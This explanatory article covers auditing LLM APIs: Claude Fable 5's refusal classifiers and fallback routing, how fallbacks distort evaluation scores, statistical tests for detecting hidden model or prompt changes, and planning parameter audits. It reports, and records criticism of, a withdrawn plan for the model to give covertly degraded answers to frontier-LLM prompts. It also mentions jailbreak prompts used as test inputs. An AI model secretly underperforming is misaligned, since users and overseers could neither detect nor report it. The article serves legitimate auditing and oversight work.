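Anthropic's model names reflect a similar distinction. In April 2026, the company decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because the model was so capable at hacking. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which is based on Mythos and would have the same hacking capabilities without safeguards, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are in effect one model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable 5, while access to Mythos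 models requires approval, for example through a verification programme for life scientists.

Fable 5's classifiers check every request. When they block one, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the server returns HTTP 200, the standard code for success, with the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal". A monitoring system that counts HTTP errors will therefore miss the refusal. The response may also give one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or other harms.

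In June, Anthropic didn't charge for refusals that arrived before any output. By September, it charged for them in biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction, where it measured few false positives. They were still free in cybersecurity and other harms, which suggests that the classifiers for those two categories flag more harmless requests, although Anthropic doesn't give the rates.

### Retrying on another model

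Another Claude model can usually answer a request that Fable 5 has declined. The developer can arrange this with the field `fallbacks`, which names up to three models to try in order. If its value is "default", Anthropic chooses a model according to the category of the refusal. Reasoning extraction has no recommended fallback, so in that case the refusal stands. The feature is in beta and requires a header with the value `server-side-fallback-2026-07-01`.

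*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained to developers that the only fallback route at launch was from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. It also warned that no switch turns fallback on for a whole account or session, so developers must request it in every call, including calls from a retry button or a helper agent.

The API is easy to confuse with Anthropic's own apps, where Claude switches models automatically. The table compares them and includes Inspect, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)'s program for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect handles the setting.

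| Where the request goes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude API | accepts `fallbacks` with the beta header |
| Claude on Google Cloud, in the version that Anthropic manages | accepts it with the beta header |
| Anthropic's batch service, for many requests at once | returns an error for that item |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | no server-side fallback |
| Inspect, through Bedrock, Vertex or Azure | Inspect ignores its fallback setting, with a warning |
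| Inspect, in batch mode | Inspect ignores its fallback setting, with a warning |
| Claude apps | switch automatically unless the user turns this off |

A tester who moves an Inspect evaluation to batch mode therefore loses the fallback, so requests that Opus 4.8 would have answered come back as refusals. Availability also changes. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed an AWS platform instead of the Google Cloud one and required a header with a different date.

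Three parts of the response identify the model that answered. The main `model` field gives its name. A `fallback` block marks where in the answer one model took over from another and gives the reason. The `usage.iterations` list records every attempt, including failed ones, and Bricken and colleagues recommend it as the most reliable of the three. For example, the opening event of a streamed answer names the requested model, so a program that saves only that event will record the wrong model if a classifier stops the answer halfway and another model takes over.

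Streaming also affects the content of the answer. If a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the existing text, so the customer gets an answer written partly by each model. If the request didn't use streaming, the server discards the partial text and the fallback model writes the whole answer. Most developers choose streaming only to make text appear sooner, so few would expect it to change what the answer says.

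Load can also affect whether a customer receives a refusal, because Anthropic returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has used up its rate limit. A tester who sent all the en-GB requests at a quiet hour and all the fr-CA requests at a busy one could find more refusals for fr-CA because of load rather than `locale`.

### How a chat stays on the fallback model

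After a fallback, the API records which model answered. For about an hour, it sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model if they include `fallbacks`. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids the charge for another attempt by Fable 5, which would probably decline again because the earlier request is still in the conversation.

Suppose a customer's third message triggers a classifier, so Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 then also answers the fourth message, about delivery times, which Fable 5 would have answered. Later turns like this one have no `fallback` block, because no model declined anything, and only `usage.iterations` and the model name reveal the switch.

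Sticky routing could also spoil a comparison between two sets of requests. The server stores a hash of the conversation's opening rather than the conversation itself, and the record applies across the whole organisation. If a tester repeats a conversation with one field changed, the second run may match the record from the first and go directly to Opus 4.8. She could wait more than an hour between runs, and should check the attempts listed in every response. The routing isn't guaranteed, so the server may try Fable 5 again at any time.

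After an automatic switch, the model menu in the apps stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The classifiers read everything that the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so the user may not have typed the text that caused the switch. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses instead and the user decides what to do.

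When several agents work on one task, only the agent that received the refusal changes model, and the others stay on Fable 5. A report that Fable 5 completed the task could then be only partly true, because another model may have done some of the work.

### The downgrade that users would not have seen

These fields would not have shown Anthropic's first plan for one category. Anthropic announced on page 13 of the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that Fable 5 would give subtly worse answers to prompts that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models). The change would "not be visible to the user". Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic was worried about competitors using Claude to build rival models, particularly in China.

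The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and argued that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model properly or use it for public-interest research.

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, a day after the launch, and said it would openly switch such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The launch guide by Bricken and colleagues had listed three categories of refusal, none of them for AI development. By 16 June, Anthropic had added a fourth, `frontier_llm`, to the documentation.

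Auditors would have found the original version very hard to detect. The response would have contained a success code, the name of the requested model and no refusal. A tester looking for worse answers would have had no undegraded answers for comparison, because no field turned the degradation off. Rewording a question until the classifier ignored it would also have changed the question. A researcher whose harmless work the classifier had flagged would not have known there was anything to report.

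One argument for hiding the switch to a fallback model, as for hiding prompts, is that a visible switch shows competitors which requests to reword. But hiding it also gives users reason to suspect every disappointing answer, including those the classifier never affected. A provider that wants users to report false positives also has to let users see them.

### The case for tiers and the objections

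The main argument for access tiers is that the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier for dangerous biology will either block some of this work or allow some preparation for attacks. Knowing that a request comes from a verified laboratory gives the provider more evidence of its purpose.

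Strict defaults can also allow an earlier release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The restrictions also affected people with ordinary questions. The day after launch, a journalist at Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking "What is protein?", though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

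On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 still fell back to another model on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic didn't publish how many fallbacks were mistakes, either before or after the retraining. After a change this large, a refusal rate measured in July may be badly out of date by September, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

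Access requirements exclude some people with good reasons to apply. For individual access to Daybreak, OpenAI requires a paid plan, proof of identity, a minimum age of 18 and, since October, a physical security key. Some regions have no access, and independent researchers can't apply for Red. OpenAI also once removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

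Verification establishes who somebody is but not what they intend, so an approved employee can still misuse a model. A thief can also use an approved account. The security key is a reasonable defence against account theft but does nothing to stop misuse by approved employees, which may be one reason OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for Red.

The rules are also partly secret. OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a failed verification. Anthropic says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards, but doesn't list them. A full list would help people fake the signals, so some secrecy is justified. But because of this secrecy, two accounts on the same plan may get different refusal rates for no visible reason, so auditors have reason to test with several accounts.

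Hiding the outcome is much harder to justify, because a provider can name the model that answered and the tier it applied without revealing how it decided. By late 2026, both companies did this for most requests, but these fields would still not show whether a classifier had become stricter for one account.

### What an evaluation has measured

Fallbacks complicate claims such as "Fable 5 solved 65% of the tasks". In a hypothetical test of 100 cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5's classifiers block 40, and Fable 5 solves 45 of the other 60. Opus 4.8 then solves 20 of the blocked tasks, so the 65% combines the two models' results.

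| What the tester reports | Score |
|---|---|
| All tasks, without fallback | 45% |
| All tasks, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 65% |
| Only the tasks that Fable 5 attempted | 75% |

The first score describes what developers get from the API by default, and the second what they get after configuring a fallback. The third leaves out the blocked tasks, which may be harder or easier than the rest. None of them measures how Fable 5 would perform without classifiers. Based on these results, it could score anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 40 blocked tasks it would have solved.

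A tester with permission to run the model with its classifiers off could find the missing number. If it were 80%, for example, that would be useful for judging the harm if somebody got past the safeguards or stole the model, but it wouldn't show how much help the public can get from Fable 5 with the classifiers on. Likewise, the 45% wouldn't show that the model is bad at hacking. Daybreak Red doesn't provide a test with the safeguards off, because it reduces refusals without removing every safeguard.

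Inspect keeps the records a tester needs to separate these cases. According to UK AISI, it stores which model produced each generation, which model the tester requested, and how many fallbacks occurred in each task. The count matters for agents, which may call a model dozens of times in one task. If Fable 5 answered the first ten calls and Opus 4.8 answered the other thirty, the result reflects both models.

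The count also includes the models that grade the answers. A grader has to read the dangerous material it is judging, so its own classifiers may fire and pass the grading to another model. Two answers of equal quality could then get different marks because different models graded them.

When a model refuses a task and there is no fallback, Inspect by default continues to the scoring stage, and the task typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. The `fail_on_refusal` option marks the task as an error instead. In the example above, it would separate the 40 tasks that Fable 5 was not allowed to attempt from the 15 that it got wrong.

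UK AISI also warns that the API doesn't report the category of a refusal once a fallback model has answered. Anthropic now describes a `trigger` entry in the `fallback` block that contains the category, so the warning may apply to an earlier version of the feature. A tester who saves the complete response, as well as Inspect's summary, can check whether the category is reported for her own requests.

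## 2022–2026: Statistical tests for a change in an API's behaviour

A saved response shows which model produced it only if the provider includes that information. A provider can retrain a model slightly, edit a hidden prompt, change the hardware or switch to a compressed copy that costs less to run, all without changing the model's name. Since 2022, researchers have developed tests to detect such changes from the answers. Most compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, or a reseller's API with the original. An auditor can use much of the same mathematics to compare the answers produced with two values of a field.

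### From benchmark scores to distributions

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested for *How Did the Model Change?* (2022). In 2023 they compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks.

Benchmarks are an expensive way to monitor a service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A score also discards most of the information in the answers. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in March and a different set of 80 right in June, its score stays the same.

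Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin took another approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They asked whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, regardless of quality. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x

where P is the distribution of one API's answers and Q is the other's. If P and Q are instead the shop assistant's answers under two values of `locale`, with everything else fixed, H₀ states that `locale` has no influence.

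Gao and her co-authors measured the gap between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to two similar answers:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here E means the average, X and X′ are answers from P, and Y and Y′ are answers from Q. The result is zero if P and Q are the same, and positive if answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

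Suppose the retailer's tester tells the shop assistant to answer the pressure-cooker question with one word, "wait" or "call", and sends the request four times with each locale.

| `locale` | Answers |
|---|---|
| en-GB | wait, wait, wait, call |
| fr-CA | call, call, wait, call |

Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Of the 16 ways to pair two en-GB answers, counting each answer with itself, 10 match, so the average of k is 0.625. The fr-CA answers give the same average. Of the 16 pairs of an en-GB and an fr-CA answer, 6 match, so the average is 0.375. MMD² is therefore 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.5.

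A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce an MMD² of at least 0.5. If `locale` has no influence, every division of these eight answers into two groups of four was equally likely. Of the 70 possible divisions, 34 give an MMD² of at least 0.5, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49. If the en-GB answers had all been "wait" and the fr-CA answers all "call", only 2 of the 70 divisions would have given an MMD² as large as the one observed, for a p-value of 0.03. With longer lists there are too many divisions to check, so a program tries a few hundred at random.

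Gao and her co-authors used a kernel that compares strings character by character. "Wait" and "call" would count as slightly similar because both have "a" as their second letter. If such a kernel only counts matching positions, it misses some differences between APIs. For example, if one API returns "cot" and "hat" equally often and another returns "cat" and "hot" equally often, the MMD² between them would be zero, because each letter is as common in each position for one API as for the other.

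The MMD test can also exaggerate a trivial difference. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a commercial API for a Mistral model with a copy on their own machine, and the MMD test reported a difference in every trial. The API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. After they restored the space, the share of trials with a reported difference fell to 21%.

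### Ranking answers against a local copy

Zhu and colleagues published a test in June 2025. The tester sends each prompt once to the API and 100 times to a local copy of the model that the provider claims to serve. At each position in each of the 101 answers, the local copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.

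The tester next finds where the API's answer falls among the local ones. If its score is higher than 37 of the 100, its rank r is 0.37 (a random number breaks ties). She repeats this for 100 prompts. If the API and the copy behave identically, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

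Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is the value that rank would have if the ranks were evenly spaced.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues added a hidden system prompt to two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to ignore its rules. They varied the share of requests that received the hidden prompt from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over these shares. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD.

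Jailbreak prompts are easy to detect because they are meant to change how the model responds to almost everything. The test did worse on subtler changes, and neither it nor MMD could reliably detect copies of Gemma and Mistral that had been compressed to 8 bits per weight.

A simpler test in the same comparison used the same prompts and scores but pooled the scores across prompts before comparing them. For hidden prompts it reached 0.85 to 0.87, almost as high as the rank test's result. So most of the rank test's advantage over MMD probably came from the scores, and from spreading 100 API calls over 100 prompts when MMD used ten prompts ten times each. But for a copy of Gemma with 4 bits per weight, the pooled test reached only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the rank test. Scores vary so much between prompts that pooling them can hide a small change, so an auditor should compare answers to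 the same prompt.

### Monitoring with a single token

Some APIs return log-probabilities with each token: the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to that token and to a few alternatives. Chauvin and colleagues found them on 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Their test, which they call log-probability tracking, sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in return. It does this ten times in each of two periods, because the values fluctuate slightly between identical requests. It then averages the values for each candidate token and computes

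S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's averages in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test turns S into a p-value.

To measure how small a change such tests can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 variants of a model by training it further on between 1 and 512 examples, adding random noise to its weights, or removing some of them. They used five open models and scored each test by how often it gave a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 0.5.

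| Test | Score on TinyChange | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two scores overlap widely, so the difference in cost is much better established than the difference in accuracy.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged a change only when S exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed.

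In February 2026, a related group removed the need for log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. Under the softmax formula, these prompts are very sensitive to small changes in the model when the temperature is low. If two tokens both have a score of 5, each has a probability of 50%. If a tiny change in the model raises one score to 5.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, too small a difference to notice easily. At a temperature of 0.001 it becomes 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

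The tester can find border inputs simply by sending many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. Such prompts exist because computers round numbers and results vary slightly with a server's load; in theory, exact ties should almost never happen. The tester collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, then repeats each prompt three times whenever she wants to check the model.

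On an extended version of TinyChange, this test scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while MMD scored 0.61 at a similar cost. The search found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight persistent changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a new one with 14 billion.

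### Five questions for a reseller

Relays are companies that resell access to other companies' models, and a dishonest one can charge for an expensive model while serving a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this substitution. The test prompts the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and each tends to favour different options.

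The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 earlier answers per question from the official API. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if both APIs had the same preferences, and gives a p-value for each question. The Cauchy combination test then merges the p-values:

T = (1/J) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

where J is the number of questions. The formula gives the smallest p-values most of the weight. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. One revealing question is enough, even if the other four are useless.

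Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. The mean p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most pairs. For the four models whose costs they examined, 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.05.

They also kept the model the same and changed its settings, which is much closer to a parameter audit. They classed changes such as adding a neutral system prompt or shortening the output limit as minor. After minor changes, the test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 as unchanged in at least 69% of runs, but it often rejected the other three models. When they added a persona, a long context or a preference for the last option, it rejected GPT-6 Sol every time. These rejections would be false alarms for someone checking a relay, since the relay was serving the right model, but an auditor testing whether a setting has an influence would count them as evidence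 that it does.

The test can't identify the cause of a difference, which Miao and colleagues explain could be another model, a hidden prompt, a tool or some other change in the service. They can estimate which known model is answering and what share of requests it receives, but their simulations assume that the share is the same for every question. With a safety fallback, the share depends on the question. A prompt asking for a random colour would never trigger a cybersecurity classifier, so the fallback model's estimated share would be zero even if the provider rerouted every question about malware.

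### One sentence in a hidden prompt

In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (May 2026) examined how much the choice of questions matters. They wrote 100 system prompts for Mistral's mistral-small model and tried to identify those that contained a hidden bias. Each prompt had four sentences, giving the assistant's expertise, its audience, its values and a general closing instruction. The prompts covered ten areas of expertise, such as personal finance and gardening.

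The prompts differed systematically only in the sentence about values. In the 50 biased prompts, Helm and colleagues told the model to prefer "time-tested, natural approaches" and to recommend them over newer ones. In the 50 neutral prompts, they replaced that sentence with an instruction to present options on their merits, whether natural or synthetic.

They then asked every configuration 200 questions. A hundred were requests for recommendations, such as what to consider when choosing a multivitamin. The researchers worded these without terms like "natural" and "organic", which could prompt a biased answer. The other hundred were factual questions whose answers the bias shouldn't affect, such as what the square root of 144 is.

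The next step was to turn the answers into something a program could classify. An embedding model converted each answer into 768 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For a set of m questions, the distance between configurations f and g was

d(f, g) = √[(1/m) Σ d²(f(q), g(q))]

where d(f(q), g(q)) is the distance between their answers to question q. (The formula is this simple because the temperature was zero and each configuration gave one answer per question.) A technique called multidimensional scaling placed the 100 configurations as points in a space of at most ten dimensions, keeping these distances as far as possible. A classifier learned from 80 points with known labels and predicted whether the other 20 were biased.

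Recommendation questions gave the fewest errors, factual questions gave the most, and a mixture of the two fell in between. This order held for every number of questions tested.

Helm and colleagues give exact accuracies for a smaller model, ministral-8b, using only relevant questions. The table also includes another of their tasks, detecting whether a company's chatbot had access to restricted documents about its finances or staff. Guessing would give 50% in both rows.

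| Number of questions | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence about values | 61% | 67% | 75% | 87% | 92% | 96% |
| Access to restricted documents | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single well-chosen question reveals little about the biased sentence, because a recipe or a budget can look much the same with or without it. Over many questions, though, the small differences add up. Access to restricted documents is easier to detect, presumably because a chatbot can't quote an internal salary it has never seen. But the questions have to cover the right documents, because a chatbot with access only to staff records looks normal when asked about finance.

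The classifier did better than chance even on answers to factual questions. The system prompt comes before every question, so a change in it can affect the style of an answer about geography. The prompts may also have differed in tone, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the other three sentences separately for the biased and neutral groups, with the sentence about values fixed. The neutral sentence is also an instruction to present options, so the classifier may partly have detected lists of options instead of a preference for natural remedies. An auditor who controls the prompts can avoid the first problem by making pairs that are identical except for the sentence about values, and can reduce the second by adding a condition without that sentence.

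### Why the questions decide what a test can detect

Helm and colleagues express the role of the questions in a formula:

d²(f(q), g(q)) = Σ αₗ(q) φₗ(f, g)

Each term in the sum represents one way systems can differ, such as a preference for natural products. φ measures how much two systems differ in that way, and α measures how strongly question q brings out the difference. If α is zero, the difference adds nothing to the distance, however large φ is. For example, a strong bias about vitamins may have no effect on an answer about a square root.

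Let ρ be the share of questions with an α of zero. The probability that m randomly chosen questions all miss the difference is

ρᵐ

If 41% of questions are useless for detecting the hidden sentence, as the paper estimates, a test with five questions will miss it 1.2% of the time. If 95% are useless, five questions will miss it 77% of the time, and the tester needs 59 different questions to bring that below 5%, because repeating a useless question doesn't help.

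Including a relevant question doesn't guarantee that the tester will detect the difference. Five relevant questions gave an accuracy of only 67% in the table above. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that dividing questions into useful and useless is an idealisation, since most questions carry at least a little information.

They also tried to find the useful questions automatically, by selecting those whose answers varied most strongly in a common pattern across the configurations. The resulting sets beat random mixtures but not the sets chosen by hand. For the hidden sentence on ministral-8b, the method divided the questions as intended 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. With a different embedding model, agreement fell to 46%.

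The calculation doesn't use the labels, so it finds whatever varies most. In this study that could have been the persona's subject as easily as its bias, because a cook and an accountant could both show their expertise when answering an open question about dinner. An auditor should therefore start with what she knows about how a field might affect the model's behaviour.

| What the field may change | A question likely to reveal it | A question likely to miss it |
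|---|---|---|
| Location text in the prompt | a request for a metaphor or a story | a sum |
| The tool list | a request for a refund | the definition of a word |
| A filter threshold | a harmless question close to the threshold | a question about boiling rice |
| The model | a choice from a list of numbers | a fact that every model knows |
| Temperature | a choice between two equally good names | a question with one obvious answer |

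The auditor also needs some questions with no apparent connection to the field, because it may influence answers in ways nobody expected. For example, questions about only voltage and currency would not have revealed that a user's country can turn up in a metaphor about time. If she uses a pilot to select the questions with the largest gaps, she has to collect new answers for the real test, since some of those gaps will have been due to chance.

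### Comparing two values of a field

For a parameter audit, the two samples come from two values of one field, such as en-GB and fr-CA for `locale`. The tester sends every question with both values, in random order and during the same period, so that an update to the model isn't mistaken for an effect of the parameter. The relay test saves money by reusing a stored reference sample, but a parameter audit needs a new one each time. The tester also starts a new session for every request so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

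Answers to different questions differ, so the tester adjusts the permutation test by shuffling labels only within each question. With one answer per value, she tosses a coin for each question to decide whether to swap its two labels, then recomputes the statistic over all the questions. With several answers per value, she shuffles the labels among each question's answers. She can use A/A pairs to check whether the test gives false alarms at the expected rate. This check is worth running because when Zhu and colleagues compared the same Llama model on two types of graphics processor, MMD reported a difference in 14% of trials, though the test's threshold was 5%.

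| Method | What it needs besides answers | Use with two values of a field |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | a suitable kernel | works directly |
| Rank test | a local copy of the model | fails for closed models in its original form |
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities | detects added prompt text, but not a change in filters |
| Border inputs | a temperature close to zero | works, but only for behaviour at that temperature |
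| Relay test | a trusted reference API | works, with one field value as the reference |
| Classification | many systems with known labels | works on single answers, with the field value as the label |

The rank test can't be run on a closed model because the tester has no copy of the model to generate the 100 reference answers. She doesn't need a copy to compare two field values, since the service can supply both samples. She could use an open model to score the answers, then compare the scores with a permutation test. A poorly chosen scoring model would make differences harder to detect but wouldn't cause false alarms.

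Log-probability tracking uses probabilities from before the temperature setting applies, so it would miss a field that only changes the temperature. It would also miss a filter that acts after the model has finished. But a single extra space in the hidden prompt might trigger it. If the provider puts today's date in the prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, a test that is sensitive enough could report a change every day.

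Border inputs suit a quick check for hidden text or a change of model, but they test the shop assistant at a temperature that its customers never get. The tester also has to find new border inputs for each model, because they rarely carry over from one model to another. Some services prevent the method entirely, as Chauvin and colleagues found on two endpoints where the provider hid the model's reasoning and they couldn't see the first token of output.

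Classification needs little adaptation to test an API parameter. The tester trains a program to predict from an answer whether `locale` was en-GB or fr-CA, then tries it on answers to questions it hasn't seen. If it is right more often than chance would explain, the answers differ between the two settings. The tester can then look at which answers revealed the setting.

All of these methods were designed mainly for text, but an API can also return a refusal, a tool call or an error. The relay test counts all answers that don't fit the requested format as one separate category. An auditor can instead give refusals, tool calls, errors and blocked answers a category each, so that if a filter blocks half the fr-CA answers, this counts as a difference rather than as missing data.

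### Differences that don't matter and differences that don't show

A small p-value shows that the answers differ, but not whether the difference matters. If `locale` only changes "color" to "colour" for British users, a test with enough answers will still reject H₀ with near certainty. One of the 37 suspected changes in the monitoring study was probably similarly minor. The returned tokens had changed but their probabilities hadn't, which Chauvin and colleagues interpret as a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. After a rejection, the tester has to read the answers and measure a practical effect, such as how often they give safe instructions.

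Failing to find a difference is even weaker evidence, because the difference may be in something the test didn't measure. Zhu and colleagues cut off every answer after 30 tokens. If the Canadian system prompt makes the model add a safety warning at the end of a long answer, a test with that limit will miss it. A test that compares only the first token will miss almost any change in length. A test that compares embeddings can miss a change in the order of steps, because "release the pressure before opening the lid" and "open the lid before releasing the pressure" can have nearly the same embedding, though only the first is safe.

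The difference may also be too rare to detect. If a field makes one answer in a thousand dangerous, 250 requests will contain no such answer 78% of the time, and one bad answer among 250 would barely change an average. A null result also doesn't cover other settings, because fields can interact, as `plan` and `locale` do in the shop's filter.

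## Choosing which fields and combinations to test

An API with a dozen fields has far too many settings to test them all. Before running a statistical test, a team has to decide which fields to vary, which values to try and which of them to combine. Most methods for making these choices come from the design of experiments and from ordinary software testing, which has long dealt with programs that have many options.

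### Agreeing what the team may test

The team first needs written permission from the owner of the service. The retailer can give permission for its own server but not for the model provider's, and the provider's rules still apply to everything the retailer's server passes on. A batch of suspicious test messages could cause the retailer's customers to lose access. The agreement should name the accounts, endpoints and dates, set a spending limit, and state which kinds of harmful request the team may send. During tests, a stand-in for the refund tool should record each call without issuing a refund.

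*LLM red teaming*, a guide from the makers of the AI testing program Promptfoo, recommends testing in an environment that closely mimics the live service, including its tools and guardrails. A copy is safer to break, but its prompts or filters may be out of date. The team can run most tests on the copy and repeat a few harmless ones on the live service to check whether the results match.

### Listing the fields

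The list of fields to consider can start with those documented in the API's schema, the formal description of the requests the API accepts. Client libraries may add others, such as a header with the library's version. Recorded traffic from the team's own apps shows what those apps send, and the server code shows which values the server reads. Account settings also belong on the list, although they never appear in a request.

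For the shop assistant, part of the list might look like this.

| Field or setting | Type and default | Owner | Stated purpose | Possible route of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `locale` | text; en-GB | website team | language and prices | prompt, filter |
| `plan` | basic or plus; the website fills it in | accounts team | choice of features | model, tools, filter |
| `session_id` | text; a new one if absent | chat team | keeping a conversation together | earlier turns |
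| `Accept-Language` header | text; the browser fills it in | nobody | the browser's preferred languages | may replace a missing `locale` |
| App version | text; none | phone app team | fault reports | none known |
| Saved delivery country | account setting; none | accounts team | delivery charges | tool output |

A field's owner can tell the team what the field is for, and without a stated purpose the team can't tell an intended influence from an undocumented one. A field without an owner deserves some suspicion. Nobody at the retailer decided to send `Accept-Language`, but a programmer may have used it as a substitute when `locale` is missing. A server can also guess a country from the caller's network address, even though the address isn't a field in the request. A tester who sends en-GB requests from an office in Leeds and fr-CA requests from a rented server in Montreal has therefore changed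 both the locale and the network address.

Fields with no known route to the model still need a quick check, because the prompt may include the whole request. The team can give each one an unusual but harmless value and search the assembled prompts for it.

### Testing from outside and reading the code

Promptfoo says black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, is more practical for most developers because they can't see inside the model. The retailer's team can't either, but it can read every rule on its own server and may be able to log the resolved configuration for each request, though the rules, the logs and the test results each leave gaps.

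| What there is to find | Tests from outside | Server code | Log of resolved configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter filter for fr-CA on the basic plan | only if a test combines the two | yes | only if somebody has sent such a request |
| A customer's country turning up in a poem | yes, with suitable questions | no | no |
| A sentence that the model provider adds | sometimes | no | no |
| Two values that lead to the same configuration | never with certainty | yes | yes, for the requests in the log |

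The last row can save a lot of work. If en-GB and en-IE produce exactly the same prompt, tools, model, sampling settings and filters, the team can test just one of them. The team has to compare the finished prompts, not the templates, because a template may insert the locale code into the prompt. The retailer's log also covers only its own server, so it may record a request to the large model without showing that the provider then passed it to a fallback.

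The team should use the code to choose tests, then run those tests from outside to find out what customers get. If the results don't match the code, the team may have read different code from what is running.

### Choosing values

Testing every possible value of a text field is out of the question. For `locale`, the team could start with seven cases.

| Case | What the request contains | What the server might do |
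|---|---|---|
| Absent | no `locale` at all | use a default, the account's country or the browser's language |
| Default | `"en-GB"` | use the British prompt |
| Ordinary alternative | `"fr-CA"` | use the Canadian prompt |
| Null | `null` | treat it as absent, clear a saved value or return an error |
| Empty | `""` | match no rule and leave a gap in the prompt |
| Placeholder | `"unknown"` | accept it as a locale and write it into the prompt |
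| Invalid | `"xx-99"` | return an error or quietly use the default |

If en-GB is the default, leaving the field out should give the same behaviour as setting it to en-GB. A difference means that the default comes from somewhere else. For example, in an approved project, leaving out OpenAI's field for cyber access tiers can give a request different safeguards from setting it to `standard`.

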